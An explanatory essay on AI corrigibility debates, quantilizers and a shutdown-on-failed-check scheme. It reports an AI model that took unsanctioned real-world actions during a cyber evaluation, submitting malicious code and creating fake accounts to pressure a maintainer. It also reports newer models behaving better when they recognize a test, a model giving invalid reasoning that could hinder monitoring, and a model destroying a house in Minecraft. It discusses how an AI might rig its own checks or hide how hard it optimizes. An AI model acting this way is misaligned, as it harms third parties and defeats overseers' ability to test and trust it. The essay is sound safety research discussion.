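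Some made-up numbers illustrate how much depends on these judgments. Suppose an AI could have any of twenty hidden flaws, each fatal to its corrigibility, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of being present. The chance that the AI has none is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If each flaw has a 2 percent chance instead, the chance of having none rises to about 67 percent. Gillen suggests calibrating such guesses against similar engineering projects and experience with how machine learning generalizes, but reasonable people could still disagree considerably. He tells readers that his arguments aren't enough to settle the matter and that they need to do the exercise with their own examples.

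### What Harms and Herd now accept

Harms says Gillen convinced him that the basin is probably a bad metaphor. People have to stop the AI, find the flaw and change the system, whereas a ball rolls into a basin on its own. A small change may also have a large effect on how corrigible the AI is, so a repair could knock it out of the basin. Harms now expects that, without better theory, engineers will stop getting useful feedback long before they have a robustly corrigible AI. He compares this to fixing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can replace parts until the noise stops, but has to run the engine to learn whether the fault is gone, and running a powerful AI to test a repair could be catastrophic.

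Gillen still thinks CAST is basically right. He thinks engineers with a good theory of how minds work would know what to look for, so testing could keep producing useful feedback.

Herd commented on the post that "there really isn't much of a basin" and that he now thinks the current path is more likely than not to kill everyone. But he disagrees with Gillen about what to do. He expects real help from roughly human-level AI that still believes it is aligned, and he thinks fairly minor changes to current techniques might make the difference, because so much about the problem remains uncertain. Gillen agreed that such AI could help, but could only picture it doing so by leading people to pause and do more basic research. He added that general uncertainty is no reason to expect any specific line of work to succeed. Herd answered that companies are building on language models whether or not researchers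 like it, so researchers have to try to align those models.

### A test case from 2026

A later incident allows a rough check on Gillen's argument, though Gillen does not make the comparison. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines a cybersecurity evaluation that went wrong in July. The evaluators had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked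 less in replays of the scenario and more often said they were in a test.

Gillen's argument predicts this pattern if training taught the newer models to behave well when they recognize a test. But it could also appear if training really improved the models and they also became better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Anthropic had faced a similar problem in September, after separate incidents. In a simulated replay of one of them, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, and they took them only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic was cautious about how far the result applies to the real world.

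This uncertainty supports Gillen's claim that engineers can't easily tell a repaired flaw from a hidden one. A finding in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also supports it: Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, which could make its reasoning harder to monitor. But the evaluators caught the behavior, reproduced it and learned something about its causes, so testing still produced useful information.

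Gillen gives such findings little weight. He calls odd behavior in language models "weakly relevant" to alignment, because it shows how poor the engineers' feedback is, but he expects developers to paper over each example soon. He thinks the real problems will come from self-improvement, large-scale learning during use and a much wider range of options. This makes his conclusion hard to test on current models, since he treats bad behavior as a distraction and would expect a patched model to behave well whether or not the patch fixed the underlying problem. His premise about prediction is easier to test. Engineers could patch a flaw, predict how the model will behave under conditions it never met in training, and then check. If their predictions kept coming true as conditions moved further from training, that would be evidence against his premise.

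## What must be understood first, and what can mild optimization add?

To predict how an AI will behave far from its training conditions, engineers would have to understand its workings much better than they do now. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen says the least that would make him optimistic is an AI whose beliefs and desires engineers can read, and whose structure they understand well enough to verify that it acts on them. He calls such designs legible architectures.

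Verification matters because a goal that engineers can read in an AI may have little effect on what the AI does. A part that represents "keep the principal informed" might guide the AI's choices, or it might only supply answers when someone asks about the AI's goals. Engineers would also have to tell beliefs from habits. An AI that asks before deleting files may believe that its principal wants to be asked, or it may have picked up a habit in training. The belief should last as long as the evidence supports it, but the habit could disappear once the AI notices that asking slows it down. Gillen wants engineers to know when and why an AI will replace such habits as it learns.

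### The problems that would remain

Gillen thinks work on alignment and corrigibility would be "tractable but hard" if the AI were legible. He lists the questions engineers would then have to answer but gives no examples, so the examples below are not his.

- How much evidence does the AI need before it replaces part of itself with an "improvement"? It might find a faster planning method that succeeds on fifty test problems. If that is enough for it to switch, it could lose a step in the old method that gave engineers time to object.
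- How do its beliefs and values drift as it learns? An AI might start out wanting results that its principal would approve of after checking them. Years of work for a busy principal could turn this into wanting results that the principal doesn't challenge.
- Can an input exploit its desires or its way of updating beliefs? A garbled report might happen to score higher on the AI's measure of "informing the principal" than any report a person could read. A carefully chosen series of messages might convince it that its principal is an impostor.
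- Is its prior reasonable? An AI that starts out thinking it probably lives in a simulation might try to please the imagined simulators instead of its principal. If engineers can't be confident in the prior, Gillen would want failsafes against the strange beliefs it might produce.
- Do the failsafes survive a great deal of thinking? An AI with a rule against irreversible actions might reason that every action is irreversible in some way, decide that the rule is meaningless and drop it.

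Gillen expects progress on these questions because engineers could learn from small experiments. They could test how one component updates its beliefs and work out what this implies for the whole AI, as a shipbuilder tests a beam to calculate what the hull will bear. This works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone, and Gillen's post doesn't argue that anyone can build a powerful AI with this property.

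Gillen told Herd that two lines of theory, both developed largely at MIRI, are good work on modeling the distribution shifts that come from self-modification, learning and reasoning. Research on tiling agents is about when an agent can trust a successor whose individual decisions it can't check in advance. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, and for improving those probabilities with more thinking. Gillen values formal work because researchers can build on each other's results, and because he thinks human reasoning is too fuzzy to guess what happens so far from experience. But both theories describe idealized reasoners, so engineers would still need an AI legible enough to compare with those reasoners.

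### Language models and the hope for a pause

Gillen thinks developers should rule out language models as a route to safe general AI. He calls them "a mixed up jumble of beliefs, heuristics, goals and algorithms", and says developers need to see these separately. He objects mainly because people don't understand the models. In comments under *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, he wrote that whether people understand an AI matters more than whether it resembles a language model. He also said that explaining a trained network as a set of components with known functions is a good goal for interpretability.

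Herd sees his research as modeling conditions out at sea, on a path that runs through language models. Gillen told him he was undermining his work by choosing the building material in advance. In the same comment, Gillen said he would bet that alignment work at OpenAI has done more harm than good, by giving people there the impression that they might be doing the right thing. When Herd answered that aligning the models companies are already building "just doesn't seem optional", Gillen said this sounded like "flag waving" and that Herd should compare how difficult each line of research is and how much difference it would make.

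Herd is right that the companies' choice makes any method that works on language models more valuable. But as Gillen points out, that choice doesn't make such a method more likely to exist. Gillen's plan has a comparable weakness, because a legible architecture helps only if developers use it, and they have little reason to wait for one.

This is why Gillen hopes for a pause. In the one good outcome he sees from using AI to improve AI, the engineers or their AI agents realize that they are nowhere near good enough at finding and fixing problems, and push to stop development while researchers work on legible architectures and the theory behind them. He expects growing evidence that developers don't know what they are doing, and he thinks events will persuade people more than arguments will. But he also expects developers to train away each embarrassing behavior as it appears, which would remove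 some of that evidence. He hopes a few people will notice the pattern anyway, but doesn't say how likely this is.

### Limiting how hard an AI optimizes

Legibility would help people find errors in an AI's goal. Mild optimization (also called soft optimization) is meant to reduce the harm from errors they miss by limiting how hard the AI pursues that goal. The LessWrong wiki entry *Mild optimization* (2025) gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. It should paint the car and stop, instead of using ever more resources to become slightly more certain that the car is pink. The underlying worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure of what we want tends to stop tracking it when optimized hard.

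Telling the AI to settle for "good enough" doesn't solve this. An AI allowed to choose any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success may still choose an extreme plan with a 99.999999 percent chance.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as plans weighted by how likely a person is to carry them out. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q.

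Suppose an AI has a million equally ordinary plans for making money on the stock market, and the one with the highest expected profit would crash the market. An agent that maximizes profit chooses that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the best 10,000 plans, so the chance of a crash is one in 10,000.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let γ be a plan's probability in the base distribution and p its probability under the quantilizer. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1:

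p = γ/q for plans in the top fraction, and p = 0 for all others.

No plan's probability can therefore rise by more than a factor of 1/q. The same limit applies to the expected harm that the utility function leaves out. With q = 0.01, a one-in-a-million disaster becomes at most a one-in-10,000 disaster, however highly the AI scores it. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that a strategy that favors one plan more heavily can't guarantee the same limit, because all the hidden harm could lie in that plan.

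The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If 1 percent of ordinary plans are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose only disastrous plans. The risk also adds up. An AI that independently took a one-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times would have about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one disaster. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on the base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

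### Choosing the limit

Designers could choose q by deciding how much expected harm they can accept. Gillen objected that they don't know what the harms are or how much is too much. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (January 2023), he instead derived q from how well the AI's learned goal generalizes, meaning how accurately it scores examples that weren't in its training data. Engineers can estimate this by holding some examples out of training and testing the learned goal on them.

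The simplest version of the calculation goes back to Taylor, whose similar proof Gillen found only a few days before posting his own. Suppose the learned scores and the true values both run from 0 to 1, and differ by k on average across ordinary plans. In the worst case, all of this error falls on the plans the quantilizer favors, where the average error can be as large as k/q. So:

guaranteed true value = average score of the top fraction − k/q.

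A smaller q raises the first term but also raises the possible error. In a made-up case where scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the best q is √(2k). An average error of 0.02 gives q = 0.2 and a guaranteed value of 0.8. With q = 0.01, the possible error would be larger than the whole scale, making the guarantee worthless. To justify q = 0.02, which is ten times more selective than q = 0.2, engineers would have to make the goal a hundred times more accurate, reducing the average error to 0.0002.

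Gillen's own version gives the AI a probability distribution over what people might value, with a limit on how badly that distribution predicts the true value of ordinary plans. The AI then samples plans in the way that gives the best result in the worst case the limit allows. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also avoids the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too unreliable.

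This greatly reduces capability. Gillen roughly compares a quantilizer with q = 0.001, drawing on human actions, to the most capable person in a thousand. Going much further would take very high certainty about what people value, and he said this requirement would strongly limit such an AI until researchers had much better ways to teach it values. The provable limits on error can also be loose. He cites a guarantee that a program that reads handwritten digits has an error below about 16 percent, when its actual error is about 1.8 percent. He admitted that developers would be tempted to bypass such a restrictive cap.

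Another problem he named is that people can only supply training examples they can evaluate, so the method gives little guidance for situations unlike any of those examples. He also said an AI might pretend to optimize less strongly than it does.

Later in 2023, a team working on mild optimization at AI Safety Camp, a research program, narrowed the case for it. They argued that an agent should simply maximize expected value if it has ideal beliefs about what people value and how wrong its own estimates might be, because it would already discount scores that look too good. Mild optimization helps when those beliefs are wrong or take too much computation, which the team expected in practice. In *Scalable Soft Optimization*, team member Benjamin Kolb later proposed testing this by training AI systems on deliberately flawed rewards and comparing quantilization with standard methods.

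Gillen warns on his profile about his older writing, so the January 2023 post is best read as a record of what he thought then. He hoped soft optimization would produce a safely limited assistant for alignment research.

### Detecting a bad plan

Gillen returned to Goodhart's law in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025). He compared extreme plans to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model finds an odd solution that fits its training data but fails on new data. Engineers detect overfitting with a validation set, data kept out of training, and Gillen looked for an equivalent for goals.

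Designers would first describe what they want in many overlapping ways, including the outcome, the kind of plan they expect and its later effects. They would give the AI some of these descriptions as its target goal and hold back the others as a validation goal. For a request for coffee, the target might be hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The held-back checks might include no loud noises, normal water and energy use, and no change in the number of people in the house. A plan that passes checks the AI never tried to satisfy is more likely to be what the designers meant. If the plan fails, they have to rework the goal.

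Designers could defeat the purpose by adjusting the goal until the plan passes, which amounts to training on the validation set. An AI that knows about the checks is a bigger problem, because it will treat them as one more obstacle. Gillen therefore suggested building the test into what the AI wants: if the target goal is correctly specified, pursue it, and otherwise shut down. It would work like this:

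1. The AI plans for this combined goal and sees that it needs to find out whether the target goal is correctly specified.
2. It simulates a planner that wants only the target goal and doesn't know about the validation checks.
3. It tests the simulated planner's plan against those checks.
4. If the plan passes, the AI pursues the target goal. If not, it shuts down.

The scheme depends on keeping the simulated planner ignorant of the checks. Gillen thought this was feasible because game-playing AIs already simulate their opponents. The AI must also treat the correctness of its goal as a fact it can discover but not change. He warned that specifying this kind of belief in an advanced AI could be very difficult.

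One commenter expected the AI to rig the test whenever it preferred one result. Gillen compared the AI to a patient who hopes for a negative result but doesn't tamper with the test, because the result determines what to do next. The commenter answered that the patient already has a reason to want the truth, whereas an AI has one only if it cares about what people really want. Gillen said the combined goal supplies that reason even if the target goal is wrong. This holds if the AI cares about whether its goal is correct, but if its designers accidentally make it care about what the test reports, it has a reason to cheat. As a backup, Gillen would make the AI value shutdown more highly than its task, so that any cheating would be aimed at switching itself off.

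Another commenter argued that the scheme would also block clever solutions, because people call an unexpected plan Goodharting only when they dislike the result. Gillen replied that a plan is Goodharting if it exploits a gap between the stated goal and the real one, so the checks should cover only things people actually want. He conceded that the post did not always follow this rule. One check in his coffee example requires the AI to use the kitchen kettle, so it would shut down a robot that sensibly heated the water in a microwave.

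In the comments, Gillen said he thought current language models mostly don't have this problem, possibly because they lean toward normal behavior and "kinda quantilize by default", but he wasn't sure this would last in a more creative system. A commenter answered with examples from the video game Minecraft, where Claude Sonnet took apart someone's house after being asked to collect wood. When asked to protect a player, Claude built walls that stopped the player from moving. Gillen accepted the general point, though he thought the first case looked more like a failure of perception or ability.

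Gillen said his scheme requires an AI whose components people already understand. The scheme therefore can't replace the legible architecture he asked for in December 2025.

### Is a mildly optimizing AI corrigible?

Gillen wrote in January 2025 that his scheme "isn't attempting to solve corrigibility", and he didn't bring up mild optimization in the debate that Shapira moderated. The closest he comes to connecting the two is in his December 2025 description of MIRI's version of corrigibility, where an agent avoids extreme or high-impact actions because it understands that it may be flawed. A quantilizer is cautious for a different reason, which is that its designers cap how selective it can be.

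He also contrasted his shutdown scheme with utility indifference, which he called unnatural. His agent doesn't have to be indifferent to shutdown, and would shut down after a failed check even if it preferred the check to pass. But the trigger is a failed check, not a person's decision, so the scheme doesn't give a principal a working stop button.

Both properties have to survive self-modification. Gillen acknowledged in 2023 that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes. MIRI suggested that a quantilizer would avoid this if handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. Gillen's best guess at a solution was to penalize plans that gain much more power than expected.

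The two ideas might still be useful together, although this is an inference from Gillen's work, not his proposal. Corrigibility would let people repair a flawed goal, and mild optimization would limit the damage before they noticed the flaw. A quantilizer might be somewhat correctable without any disposition to accept correction, as long as ordinary plans rarely involve resisting it. But a base distribution modeled on people may not meet this condition, because people often try to prevent interference with their work. If one ordinary plan in a hundred includes some way to avoid interruption, and those plans score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose one of them every time.
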